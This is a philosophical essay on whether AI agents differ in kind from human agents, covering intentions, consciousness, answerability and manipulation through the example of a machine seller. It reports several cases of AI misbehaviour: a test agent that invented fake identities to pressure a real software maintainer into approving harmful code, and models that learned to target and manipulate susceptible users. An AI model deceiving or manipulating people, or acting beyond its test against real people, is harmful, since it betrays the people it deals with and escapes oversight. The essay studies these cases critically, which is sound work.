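If an intention is an internal state that represents an aim and steers behaviour towards it, these results suggest that language models have something like intentions. But the readings are lists of words without grammar and, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not show how the model combines them. If "fear" and "floor" appeared while the machine seller was composing its message, the seller might be aiming to frighten the buyer or only registering that she was already frightened.

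Asking the machine wouldn't settle the matter. Dehaene and Naccache recall a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. They say that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour too.

### Why a workspace does not show experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "conscious" in 1995. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found a structure that resembles access consciousness, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

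Researchers developed workspace theory largely by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. As Butlin and colleagues point out, such comparisons can miss conditions that both kinds of state share. Someone who compared the lit and unlit rooms of a house would learn about the switches but might never notice the power supply, and would be wrong to expect a switch to produce light in a house without power. A living body may be a similar background condition. People have one whether or not a particular piece of information is conscious, so the comparison can't show whether consciousness depends on it.

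The J-space may also resemble the theory's workspace only partly. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations that the model can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which the current contents affect what can enter next. The researchers also haven't found the separate, specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to connect.

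Even if the workspace were conscious, the machine would not necessarily have anything at stake. When the researchers made the model continue from an answer it disfavoured, "BUT" appeared in the J-space, and "damn" appeared when it failed to suppress a thought as instructed. These words need not indicate frustration. A person can think about the word "pain" without being in pain, and Butlin and colleagues observe that merely thinking something is bad does not itself feel bad.

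Dehaene and Naccache are less sympathetic to the worry that something is missing. On their theory, being conscious of information consists of that information entering the workspace, and they suspect that people who demand a further ingredient still believe, without admitting it, in a soul or a vital force. Yet they also stress how different Claude is from a person. It has no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain, and conversations do not change its connections, so it has no lasting memory of them. They find it very hard to imagine what it would be like to be conscious for one short conversation and then switch off.

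More experiments of this kind are unlikely to settle the dispute, because supporters of workspace theory and of the living-body view can accept every result and still disagree about what consciousness is. The claim that machines feel nothing is therefore the weakest part of this version of the objection, since it is unproven, though nobody has shown it to be false. Butlin and colleagues think the findings should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain.

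### Whose goals the machine pursues

A critic could also accept that the machine seller pursues a goal but argue that the goal belongs to the shop's owner. She wants sales, and the machine carries out her wish.

*Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* (Tollon, 2019) sets out the philosopher Deborah Johnson's version of this argument. Johnson holds that the intentions of designers and users together fully determine whatever aims a system has. A search engine, for example, returns results because its designers built it to do so and a user typed in a query. She accepts that a machine can take over a human task, but argues that a traffic light is not morally the same as a police officer directing traffic, because only the officer has her own beliefs and desires to act on.

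Johnson accepts calling machines autonomous as long as people keep the engineering sense of the word separate from the moral one. Tollon objects to the word in both senses. In the engineering sense, it means independence from human control. Tollon points out that developers prepare a system, run it, find an error and then prepare it again, so humans remain involved throughout the cycle. He concludes that "autonomous" does not describe how people actually design such systems. Johnson ties the moral sense to a human freedom that earlier causes do not determine. Philosophers have disputed for centuries whether anyone has such freedom, and Tollon sees no reason to bring that dispute into a discussion of machines.

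The point about design does not show that a machine lacks operational autonomy once it is running. Pilots regularly return to the simulator, but they still fly the plane themselves in between. Tollon's criticism of Johnson is also a problem for the view that machines differ in kind from human agents, since it removes her reason for treating human goals as special. He also expects machines to set their own goals one day, but he offers this as an intuition, without an argument.

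In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth" and describes AI as something corporations produce. But she also describes the autonomy of nations as a continuum, because every nation depends on others and none fully controls what happens inside its borders. If the autonomy of machines and people is also a continuum, a machine whose goals come from a company may have very little autonomy, but it differs from a person in degree.

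Dennett challenges the argument by asking where human goals come from. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by hibernating. You build a robot to carry your capsule, find energy and keep you safe. Since you will be unconscious, it has to judge situations you never foresaw and set its own subsidiary goals, and some of its projects may take decades. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause. Dennett argues that if we say the robot's goals are only borrowed from yours, we have to say the same about our own goals, because natural selection built our bodies and brains to carry our genes into the next generation. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised by how readily philosophers dismissed this idea, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

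A robot's builder had a purpose and natural selection has none, but this difference does not show that only people have goals of their own. People can also get their goals from someone with a purpose. Parents who want their daughter to take over the family shop may shape her ambitions on purpose from the time she can walk. If she grows up wanting to run it, few people would say that the ambition is really her parents' and that she has none.

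If having goals of one's own means having goals that came from nobody else, the weak point in this version is therefore its claim that people have them. More plausibly, the ambition is the daughter's own because she can ask whether she wants the shop and can walk away from it. This ability is personal autonomy, and the machine seller, whose goal is fixed, lacks it. But a defender of the kind view who appeals to this ability can no longer rely on where the machine's goals came from, and has to show that no machine could learn to question its goals.

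Machines also pursue goals their makers did not intend. Developers have to turn what they want into something a computer can measure, and the two may not match. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time, which its developers may call satisfaction. Such a system can learn to keep people watching long after they would rather have stopped.

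In August 2026, the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a more striking case. AISI had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to press the human maintainer of a public software project to approve a harmful change. A maintainer spotted the harmful code and refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

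The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, though AISI reports similar behaviour in runs where one was available.

The agent was still trying to complete the task its testers had set, so the case shows a machine choosing its own means, but not adopting a new final goal. The same would be true of a salesman who forged a reference to meet a target he had been given, and we would call the forgery his own idea. An important difference is that the salesman would know his customer was real, whereas AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and how far it took the episode to be a fictional test.

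### What is different for the buyer

Suppose the machine seller has no understanding, feelings or goals of its own, and the human seller has all three. Each has the same conversation with the buyer, word for word. The buyer pays the same price for the same washing machine and worries just as much about her floor. If the leak sensor is a waste of money, it is equally wasteful in both cases.

Whether her beliefs about the seller are true may depend on whether the seller is a human or a machine. Suppose the seller wrote, "I'm so sorry about your floor," and she trusted the advice more because she took this as a sign of goodwill. A human might have meant it, or might have been pretending in order to make the sale. If a machine feels nothing, the sentence is false whenever the machine writes it, and a buyer who knew this would have no reason to take it as a sign of goodwill. So she would have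 reason to want to know whether the seller was a human or a machine, even if the washing machine would be the same either way.

The sellers might also have responded differently if the buyer had written something else. If she had mentioned that she had just lost her job, pity might have stopped the human from pressing her to buy the sensor. A developer could train a machine to stop at the same point by making it give more weight to the buyer's interests. This difference would also disappear if the two sellers would have acted alike in every conversation they might have had with her, but one pair of matching transcripts does not show that they would.

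People may also be less wary of machines, for reasons that have little to do with whether machines have minds. Crook argues that we recognise agents by signs such as a body, self-propelled movement and persistence over time. A video recommender shows few of these signs, yet it adapts to its viewers and pursues its goal effectively, so people may not realise that they are dealing with something that works against their plans. This worry applies less to the washing-machine chat, because the buyer can see that someone or something is trying to sell to her.

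How much the missing property matters depends on what the person wanted from the conversation. The buyer wanted a washing machine. But a widower might write every evening to a correspondent who asks how he slept and knows his late wife's name. If he finds out that nobody at the other end has ever felt anything for him, he loses something he thought he had, even though every message comforted him. Zsuzsanna Balogh, writing in the same journal issue as Tollon, argues that communication with robots lacks the "thick intersubjectivity" of communication between people, and calls for safeguards against misguided emotional attachment.

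If machines really do lack feeling, that lack meets the test for a difference in kind in the widower's case, because he wanted the company of someone who cared about him. In the buyer's case, it matters only to the extent that she relied on the seller's sympathy in deciding what to buy.

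## The objection that a machine cannot answer to the people it deals with

A week after buying the washing machine, the woman goes back to the chat window and types, "You kept bringing up my floor because you could see that it frightened me." The human seller might deny it, blame the sales targets, or feel ashamed and apologise. The machine seller might send an apology in the same words. Some people who think the two sellers differ in kind would say that only the human has answered her.

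The objection rests on the relationship between buyer and seller. A buyer can blame a human seller who manipulated her, accept or refuse an apology, and hurt the seller's feelings in return. The seller knows throughout that she may judge what was said. She can send an equally angry message to a machine, but on this view there is nobody for her to hold to account.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

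In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) starts from how much we care what other people's actions show about their attitude to us. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Similarly, you are grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not to someone whose plans benefited you only as a side effect. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show us.

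Strawson then asks what makes resentment fade, and finds two very different sorts of excuse. If the human seller says, "I had no idea the floor upset you," and the buyer believes it, she stops resenting the remark but still expects consideration from the seller. If she learns that the seller is a six-year-old using a parent's keyboard, she stops expecting consideration, at least in the same way. She moves towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". One can still fear or pity such a person, and even feel some kinds of love for him. But Strawson says that one cannot quarrel or reason with him, though one can fight or negotiate with him.

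People who think machines differ in kind from human agents apply this to the machine seller. A buyer who dislikes its tactics can close the window, report it to the shop or learn which phrases make it offer a discount, all of which are ways of managing it. If managing is the only sensible way to deal with any machine, then having no second party to quarrel with changes how we should judge the interaction, which is what a difference in kind requires.

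The machine's apology looks especially hollow on this account. Strawson holds that a person who asks for forgiveness partly admits that their action showed an attitude the other person could properly resent, and partly repudiates that attitude. The person who forgives accepts the repudiation and gives up the resentment. If the machine never had an attitude to the buyer, it has nothing to repudiate. Its developers might retrain it so that it never again frightens a customer, a lasting change that many human apologies don't bring, but the buyer would then be benefiting from a repair rather than receiving an apology.

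Strawson argues that we stop resenting someone with severe delusions because we think he is unable, "in some or all respects", to take part in ordinary relationships, not because we have concluded that causes settled his behaviour. If determinism is true, earlier causes settle everything that happens, including every human act. The fact that a program determines what a machine writes is therefore not enough to show that nobody should resent the machine. Anyone who argues that machines differ in kind from people has to name the inability that puts the machine in the same position as the person with delusions.

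The most likely basis for this objection in Strawson's paper is the lack of a moral sense. He describes a person who never feels guilt, remorse or obligation, and says that others tend not to see such a person as a member of the moral community. But whether a machine can feel guilt is a question about its inner life, so an objection meant to concern only the relation between the parties depends on the unsettled dispute about whether machines can feel.

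Strawson observes that people sometimes take the objective attitude even to normal adults, treating them as creatures to be handled for one's own purposes. A human seller who returns to the ruined floor because it works is doing this, so at that moment both sellers are treating the buyer in much the same way. But Strawson thinks we cannot keep up this attitude to ordinary people for long, and a single sentence from the buyer may be enough to make the human seller see her as someone who has been badly treated. The machine could make the same change only if it were capable of an attitude other than the objective one.

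### What a complaint asks for

Stephen Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, gives a more exact account of what the buyer wants when she complains. He imagines that someone is standing on your foot and compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. The first is to get him to see that you are in pain and feel sympathy for you, which a grimace could do without your addressing him. His reason would then be that pain is bad, which would be a reason for anyone able to relieve it.

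If someone is standing on your foot, you might demand that he get off. The demand gives him a reason to move only if he accepts your authority to make it. If he does, he must also accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this kind of reason second-personal, because it exists only where one party can address a claim to another and hold that party answerable.

Darwall's definitions refer to one another. A seller is responsible to a buyer if the buyer has the authority to make a valid claim on the seller, and a claim is valid if it falls within an authority of that kind. Darwall accepts this circularity and concludes from it that premises that leave out these notions cannot establish a conclusion that contains them.

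If he is right, the expected-utility model of an agent cannot show that either seller owes the buyer anything. Even if a seller gives her interest so much weight that the seller never frightens her, the calculation does not imply that she was entitled to this treatment or could have complained if she had not received it, so her authority to insist on it has to come from something other than the calculation.

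Another of Darwall's examples shows why a rule against frightening the buyer would not be enough either. He describes a man who avoids stepping on people's feet and treats this as the most important rule there is, but denies that anybody has the authority to demand it of him. Darwall says this man respects the rule but not the people it protects. A machine seller whose designers have removed the frightening message from its options is similar. It will not frighten the buyer, but she has no special standing with it, whereas a person whom someone has wronged can demand compensation, waive it or forgive.

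A shop could easily train its program to apologise and offer a refund whenever a customer objects, but the program might still not be responding to the complaint as a complaint. Darwall's remarks about law suggest why. He says that to respect the law is to recognise its authority, which differs from the respect a fighter has for his opponent's left jab. A program that gives way because complaints lower its score respects them in the way the fighter respects the jab.

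Some human sellers do this too, and apologise only to protect their ratings. One can partly test for the difference by looking at cases where the harm a complaint could do to the seller doesn't match its merit. A seller that responds only to the harm will give in to an unfair complaint from a customer with a large following, and ignore a fair one that nobody else will see. A seller that recognises the buyer's authority should reject the first and act on the second. Nothing obvious prevents a machine from passing this test, and if one did, a critic who still denied that it recognised anybody's authority would need grounds other than its conduct.

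### Understanding between two people

Zsuzsanna Balogh argues that the relation is already missing in the encounter itself. She imagines lying in a hospital bed after having her tonsils removed, in pain and hardly able to speak. Her mother comes in, sees how she is, straightens the blanket and gives her a sip of water. Balogh notices that her mother is upset and smiles to reassure her, and her mother smiles back.

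Balogh calls this thick intersubjectivity. The mother grasps her daughter's particular condition from her face and body, without having to work it out. Each is aware of the other as someone with a point of view, and the daughter's smile responds to what her mother feels about her. In thin intersubjectivity, one party understands only that the other is in some kind of difficulty. A friend may sit with a victim of abuse, for example, without any idea what the experience was like.

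Balogh argues that thick intersubjectivity can exist only between subjects, which she defines as embodied beings aware of their own perspective, their own bodies and the boundary between themselves and others. Her main example is Pepper, a humanoid robot that more than 500 Japanese homes for the elderly were using when she wrote in 2019. Pepper monitors people's facial expressions, tone of voice and gaze, and responds to them, which she regards as only signal processing. She thinks such robots display at most thin intersubjectivity, which she also considers plausible for pets.

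Her argument rests partly on the claim that robots have no inner life, and that part repeats the objection about feeling. Her further point is that mutual awareness matters. Being looked after by someone who can see that you have noticed her worry is different from being looked after efficiently.

But thick intersubjectivity is a poor way to distinguish the two sellers. As Balogh describes it, it depends on seeing a face and a body, and neither seller can see the buyer. The human must infer her fear from typed sentences, as the program does. A typed conversation with a human stranger may therefore contain very little of what Balogh values. A daughter who replaced her own visits with a robot's would take away a great deal of it.

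### A new type of partner

Perhaps the machine seller belongs to a third category, distinct from both participants in Strawson's sense and things merely to be managed. Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* that some interactions between people and machines are a new type of social interaction, "different in kind" from interactions with adults, children or animals, but more than the use of a tool.

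Strasser and Wilby argue that a machine can have minimal agency, enough to do its part in a joint activity while lacking much of what its human partner has. They reject two more demanding accounts of what it takes to act with others. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single intention without a large, coherent network of beliefs. To intend to pour coffee, for example, one has to understand that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby object that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint activities without such a network, and that if there is a sharp line between having one and lacking one, it is hard to see how a child could cross it gradually. They also reject Searle's claim that intentions must be biological, since living bodies may be only one way of producing agency.

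Strasser and Wilby argue that an autonomous, goal-driven machine lacks the ability to choose and reconsider its ends. They propose treating it as fully rational in pursuing a goal and not rational at all in assessing one. They call this way of predicting and explaining what it does the AI-stance, and place it between Dennett's design stance and his intentional stance.

The buyer might ask a human seller, "Is this really how you want to earn your living?" and the question could lead the seller to give up the goal. If Strasser and Wilby are right, she can persuade the machine only that frightening her is a bad way to make a sale.

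Their view has two weak points. They rely on the claim that machines able to reconsider their ends are unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, so the difference they describe depends on the current state of technology. They also hold that a machine behaves rationally only within the domain its makers designed it for. That is true of a chess computer, but a seller built on a modern language model can switch straight from spin speeds to divorce law.

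They say that it seems senseless to blame or forgive a machine and that nobody knows how to punish one. They still suggest that a person and a machine might share responsibility for a joint outcome, within a limited domain. A person who could not have predicted what the machine would do, or reacted in time to stop it, might deserve a smaller share. This works better for a pilot and an autopilot than for a buyer and a seller, who want different things. It is also unclear what the buyer gains from assigning a share of the blame to a machine that can neither accept it nor make amends.

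### People who answer only in part

Defenders of the degree view first reply that many humans cannot fully answer for what they do either. A four-year-old who cries to get a second biscuit is influencing her father skilfully, but he would be foolish to resent it as he would if his brother did the same. Even so, he may tell her that it isn't fair on her sister, which gives her a reason as well as training her. Strawson allows that the two attitudes can be present in the same situation, and his phrase "in some or all respects" implies that a person can be outside ordinary relationships to varying degrees.

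Anonymous strangers are a weaker example. A man who sells fake concert tickets under a false name knows the buyer will never find him. She can't make him answer for it, but he is still a proper target for her resentment, and if the police did find him, he could admit what he had done. He has arranged never to use his ability to answer, whereas on the view that machines differ in kind, a machine lacks that ability altogether.

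Psychopaths are a harder case for the view that the machine differs in kind. Suppose the human seller understands that people will judge him and argues fluently about right and wrong, but has never felt guilty. If being answerable requires a capacity for guilt, he is no more answerable to the buyer than the machine is. If it requires only fluent argument and an understanding of others' judgments, a machine might one day have both, or might have them already.

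A defender of the kind view can accept that a few humans, like the machine, cannot answer to others. Being answerable may not be necessary for being human, just as having two arms is not. The important difference would then be between those who can answer and those who cannot, and whether a seller is human would only be a good indication of whether the seller can answer. Partial cases also do not prove that the difference is one of degree, because by Adler's test a child who is slightly answerable still differs in kind from a machine that is not answerable at all. Defenders of the degree view therefore have to show that machines can answer at least a little.

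### Machines that give reasons

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a machine could answer to the people it deals with. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by causes, such as brain chemistry or circuitry, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by causes, because nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito thought about whether to bite. When someone holds his breath to stop his hiccups, his brain causes the behaviour, but he also has a reason for it.

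Hooker applies the test to a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, the robot explains that its joints are rusting and that water would make the rust worse. When she asks how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust at a regular check and told it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. If the owner can routinely talk to the robot in this way, Hooker says, it is rational to regard the robot as an agent, even if it has no feelings and she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

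Hooker argues that if we choose to interact with machines as though they were agents, and can rationally explain what they do by their reasons, we are committed to regarding them as agents. The owner could not then treat her conversation with the robot as a convenient pretence. He points out that people have at times refused to recognise humans of another race or religion as moral agents, although those humans plainly acted for reasons. The owner would also have real obligations to her robot. She could not lie to it merely for convenience, or throw it away because she wanted a newer one.

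Answering to somebody takes more than giving a reason, though. Darwall's man who avoids stepping on people's feet can explain his rule and still deny that he owes anyone an explanation. Hooker's robot has told its owner why the dishes are dirty. To answer to her, it would also have to be able to recognise that she was entitled to clean dishes, or to advance warning about the rust, and that it had let her down. The example could be extended to include this ability, but the capacity to give reasons does not guarantee it.

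His theory also has an awkward consequence for human manipulators. Hooker holds that an agent's reasons for an act must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Lying just because it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies. He adds that behaviour that fails the test has no coherent reasons behind it and so is not action, which is how he can say that a truly autonomous machine is an ethical one. If frightening customers fails the test, then the human seller who did it was not acting. Hooker can still call her behaviour wrong, and he still counts her as an agent because she can act at other times, but the buyer wanted to complain about something she did.

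Hooker proposes that, because causes determine all behaviour, we drop the notion of responsibility for both humans and machines and ask which incentives lead to good conduct. This treats the two sellers alike, but only by denying the human the answerability that the objector says the machine lacks. Strawson had already found a gap in accounts that justify blame by its usefulness in regulating behaviour. These accounts leave out the fact that a buyer who resents what the seller did is not estimating whether her resentment will improve future sales talk.

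### Making the shop answer

Hooker suggests that it may sometimes help to hold manufacturers liable for the conduct of autonomous machines in the same way that American strict liability holds them liable for defective products, however careful the design. Strasser and Wilby mention liability insurance for the machines themselves. Either arrangement could get the buyer her money back.

The objector will say that this concedes the point. A shop that pays for what its machine did is like a farmer who pays for what his bull did to a neighbour's fence, and nobody thinks the bull has answered to the neighbour. Employers often have to pay for what their human staff do too, but the buyer can also hold the salesperson to account, whereas a buyer who dealt with a machine can hold only the shop to account.

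The shop may also be a poor substitute. Its owner never decided to frighten any customer. She may be guilty of carelessness, but the buyer is complaining of a different wrong. Tollon calls the general problem a responsibility gap, in which it is unclear who, if anyone, deserves blame for what a machine has done. He also notes a possible "retribution gap", in which people strongly want to punish someone for harm a machine caused, but no human is an appropriate target.

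How much this matters depends on why the buyer is complaining. If she wants a refund and a change in the way the shop sells, an accountable owner is enough, and she may get both sooner than from a defensive salesperson. But if she wants whoever frightened her to admit it was wrong, money from the owner will not satisfy her.

### How people treat a partner they believe to be a machine

Strawson's account suggests that people who think they are dealing with a machine will show less resentment and gratitude, and perhaps less consideration. Researchers can test this with economic games, because acting on these attitudes costs players money.

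In a simple cooperation game, two players might start with ten coins each, and if one gives up her ten, the other receives twenty. If both give, both finish with twenty, and if neither does, both finish with ten. But each player does better by keeping her coins, whatever the other does. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, so a player who rejects a stingy offer gives up money for the satisfaction of not putting up with it. In either game, an experimenter can replace one player with a program and vary what the human player believes about it.

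*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews many studies of how people behave with machines. In general, people who know their partner is a machine cooperate and share less, and demand and exploit more. Their gratitude, anger and sense of fairness are weaker and vary less. This is roughly what we would expect from Strawson's account.

Experiments with larger groups help to separate the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about that partner. Researchers have placed programs that always cooperate in networks of human players. A few programs could increase cooperation when the players did not know about them, especially if the programs were well spread through the network. Groups in which players could identify the programs did no better than all-human groups. In another experiment, players knew that some participants were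 programs but not which ones, and cooperation rose slightly among the programs' immediate neighbours but not significantly across the whole network. These were separate experiments, and hidden programs did not always help, so the results only tentatively suggest that the same generous behaviour achieves less when people know it comes from a machine.

Some research suggests that people are briefer and less polite with chatbots, and more inclined to swear at them. Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, say it is unclear whether this is because the machine will take no offence or because rudeness to it has no repercussions. If people are ruder because they think a machine can't be wronged, that favours a difference in kind. If they are ruder because they expect to get away with it, they should be nearly as rude to an anonymous human who can't retaliate, and the difference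 would be one of degree.

People do not always treat machines as mere things. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, people return favours from computers, can be as polite to them as to humans, and feel distress when they see someone mistreat a robot. They also judge machines more harshly than humans for mistakes and harm. Strasser and Wilby may be right that blaming a machine is senseless, but people readily do something that looks very like it.

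As in the example of the two sellers, an experiment on supportive messages can hold the words constant. Researchers could give two groups of lonely people the same message, telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. Any difference in how well understood the groups feel must then come from their belief about who wrote it. The experiment cannot show whether the writer understood anybody, since the result would be the same if what the groups were told was false.

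The games have this limitation too. A player's decision to trust a hidden program or exploit a labelled one does not show whether the program is a participant in Strawson's sense, because people make mistakes in both directions. Harel and Marron wonder how a human agent would feel on discovering that a customer had taken him for a machine. He would have good reason to be offended, because the customer's belief did not make him any less answerable.

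People's feelings do not always follow their beliefs. Balogh cites research at the University of Brighton on Paro, a robotic seal that responds to stroking and to its name. People with dementia responded in various ways, but Paro soothed them and reduced their agitation, and indicators of their well-being rose. Some of them may not have understood what Paro was. But customers of a Japanese service that hires out human actors to play an absent parent or a partner know they are paying for a performance, and Balogh reports that some become attached to the actors anyway.

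## Whether manipulation requires a manipulator with intentions

A buyer who tells a seller "you kept bringing up my floor because you could see that it frightened me" is accusing the seller of manipulation. A human seller might reply that she never meant to frighten anyone. If lack of intent is a defence, it would answer every such complaint against a machine without intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a defence because they disagree about how much of a mind a manipulator needs.

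### How guilty the mind must be

Some definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to have certain knowledge or intentions. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and knows that they are bad. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Shakespeare's Iago fits both descriptions, because he poses as Othello's loyal friend while planting evidence that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful.

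Ordinary manipulators are often less devious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in discussing such views, that a teenager who nags his parents for a phone makes no secret of what he wants. Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to take a trip to New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike thinks she ought to feel guilty, so he isn't giving her a reason he thinks is bad. Most people would still say that he manipulated her. The human seller may be in the same position if she sincerely thinks that anyone with a ruined floor should worry about leaks.

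Marcia Baron defends a weaker requirement in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014). She argues that it can be enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants and be reckless about the means. Such a manipulator shows too little concern for the other person as an agent who makes up her own mind, and need not be aware of having this aim.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Children are another reason not to make complicated intentions a requirement for manipulation, since most parents would reject a theory on which a four-year-old is too young to manipulate them.

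These accounts still require the manipulator to have a mind. Joan does not know why she gives the presents, but her hurt feelings and her wish for attention explain them. The machine seller can lack concern for the buyer, as any inanimate object can, but Baron also requires an aim. Whether the machine has an aim in her sense depends on whether it has intentional states, which nobody has settled. If it has none, then on Baron's and Manne's accounts only the human seller manipulates the buyer.

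### Defining manipulation by its effect on the target

Barnhill's own definition doesn't mention the manipulator's mental state. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest. Robert Noggle, who proposed a similar account in 1996, lists some of these ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. The seller's third mention of the ruined floor may make the buyer fall short of two of these ideals, if she becomes more frightened than the risk of a leak warrants and stops thinking about the price.

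Noggle judged such faults by the influencer's own standards. By that test, Mike would not count as manipulating his daughter, because he thought her guilt was appropriate, and whether the machine seller manipulates would depend on whether it has any standards. Judging by what really suits the situation does not require knowing what the influencer believed.

Allen Wood also focuses on the influence. He prefers to use words such as "manipulation" for objective facts about a situation, so that a moral argument can start from something besides disapproval. He does not think manipulation has to involve deceit, and finds it appalling that advertisements can manipulate people without deceiving them.

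If manipulation depends only on how the influence affects the target, then either both washing-machine sales are manipulative or neither is, because the buyer reads the same words and feels the same fear in both.

### Behaviour that is there because it works

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and colleagues (2022) argue in *Manipulative Machines* that influence alone is too broad a test of manipulation. Their counterexample is a streak of mud that looks like a crack. Suppose it is on the door of the cheapest washing machine in the shop, and a customer who mistakes it for a crack buys a more expensive model. The mud has given him a false belief and a groundless fear and cost him money, but nobody would say it manipulated him.

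*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short restatement of their argument, gives a similar example with a person in place of the mud. Daniel has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very much like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

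Pepp and colleagues add a condition about why the influence occurs. On their account, a feature or a piece of behaviour is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
- It is there partly because it tends to have that influence.

The mud is on the door because someone wheeled the machine through a puddle, and Daniel's reaction to the stranger's looks does not explain why the stranger looks that way. Neither the mud nor the stranger's looks therefore meet the second condition.

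In an imaginary case, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users of every political persuasion extremist videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Both sympathisers and people disgusted by the videos watch and click. The engineer foresaw none of this and so does not seem to be the manipulator. But on this account the algorithm manipulates users, because it shows them the videos partly because the videos keep them watching for longer than they would rationally have chosen to.

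The human seller meets the second condition if she brings up the floor again because frightened customers buy. The machine seller meets it if its training reinforced dwelling on damage because doing so produced sales. But a seller built on a language model might mention the floor again only because people in the conversations it learned from tend to talk at length about their kitchens. It would then be no more manipulative than a chatty human who did the same.

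A message the machine has just invented is harder to judge than a video an algorithm has recommended a million times, because the message has no record of success that could explain why the machine sent it. The explanation would have to be a more general tendency that training rewarded, or a prediction about this particular buyer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues, 2024) reports a habit of this sort in language models trained to win approval from simulated users. Even when only about 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulative strategies, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. The researchers had not programmed these tactics, which the models adopted because they won approval.

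The second condition still counts some odd things as manipulators. If babies' large eyes and round faces evolved partly because they make adults protective, then by that condition a baby's face manipulates every adult who picks the baby up. Similarly, if the shop's owner notices that the muddy machine sends customers to more expensive models and tells the staff not to wipe it, the mud stays on the door because of its effect. But it seems more natural to say that the owner, rather than the mud, is manipulating customers.

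That suggests that the claim that machines manipulate people may be loose talk, a possibility Pepp and colleagues also consider. Someone who says that an app manipulates her may mean that the company does it through the app. This reading fits cases where somebody planned the effect, but in the Instagram example nobody did. One can also say that only agents with intentions manipulate in the strict sense, and that machines do so in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences.

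The remaining option is to choose whichever concept of manipulation serves us best, whatever the word has meant until now. A concept that does not require intentions lets us call the algorithm the manipulator and ask whether the company took enough care before releasing it, without first finding out what a particular engineer intended. This is a good reason for a regulator to adopt the concept, but it does not show that the algorithm does what Iago did. Someone deciding whom to resent might reasonably choose a concept that requires intentions.

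### Indifference to the target's reasons

*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) defines manipulation as aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they may have for doing so. The manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

On this definition, the same message can be manipulative or not, depending on how the sender chose it. The seller's first mention of the leak sensor gives the buyer a good reason to want one. But the message was still manipulative if the seller would have sent any other message that sold equally well, including one that gave her no reason. Klenk discusses a similar example from Moti Gorin, of a politician who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win votes.

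The influence does not have to be hidden either. Klenk describes Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that somebody hopes to profit from it, but she still begins to have doubts about not having children.

By this standard much selling is manipulative, because sellers often don't care whether they show customers the reasons for or against buying. Klenk accepts this. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral description and treats whether a given case is wrong as a separate question. Readers who use the word as an accusation will find the definition too broad.

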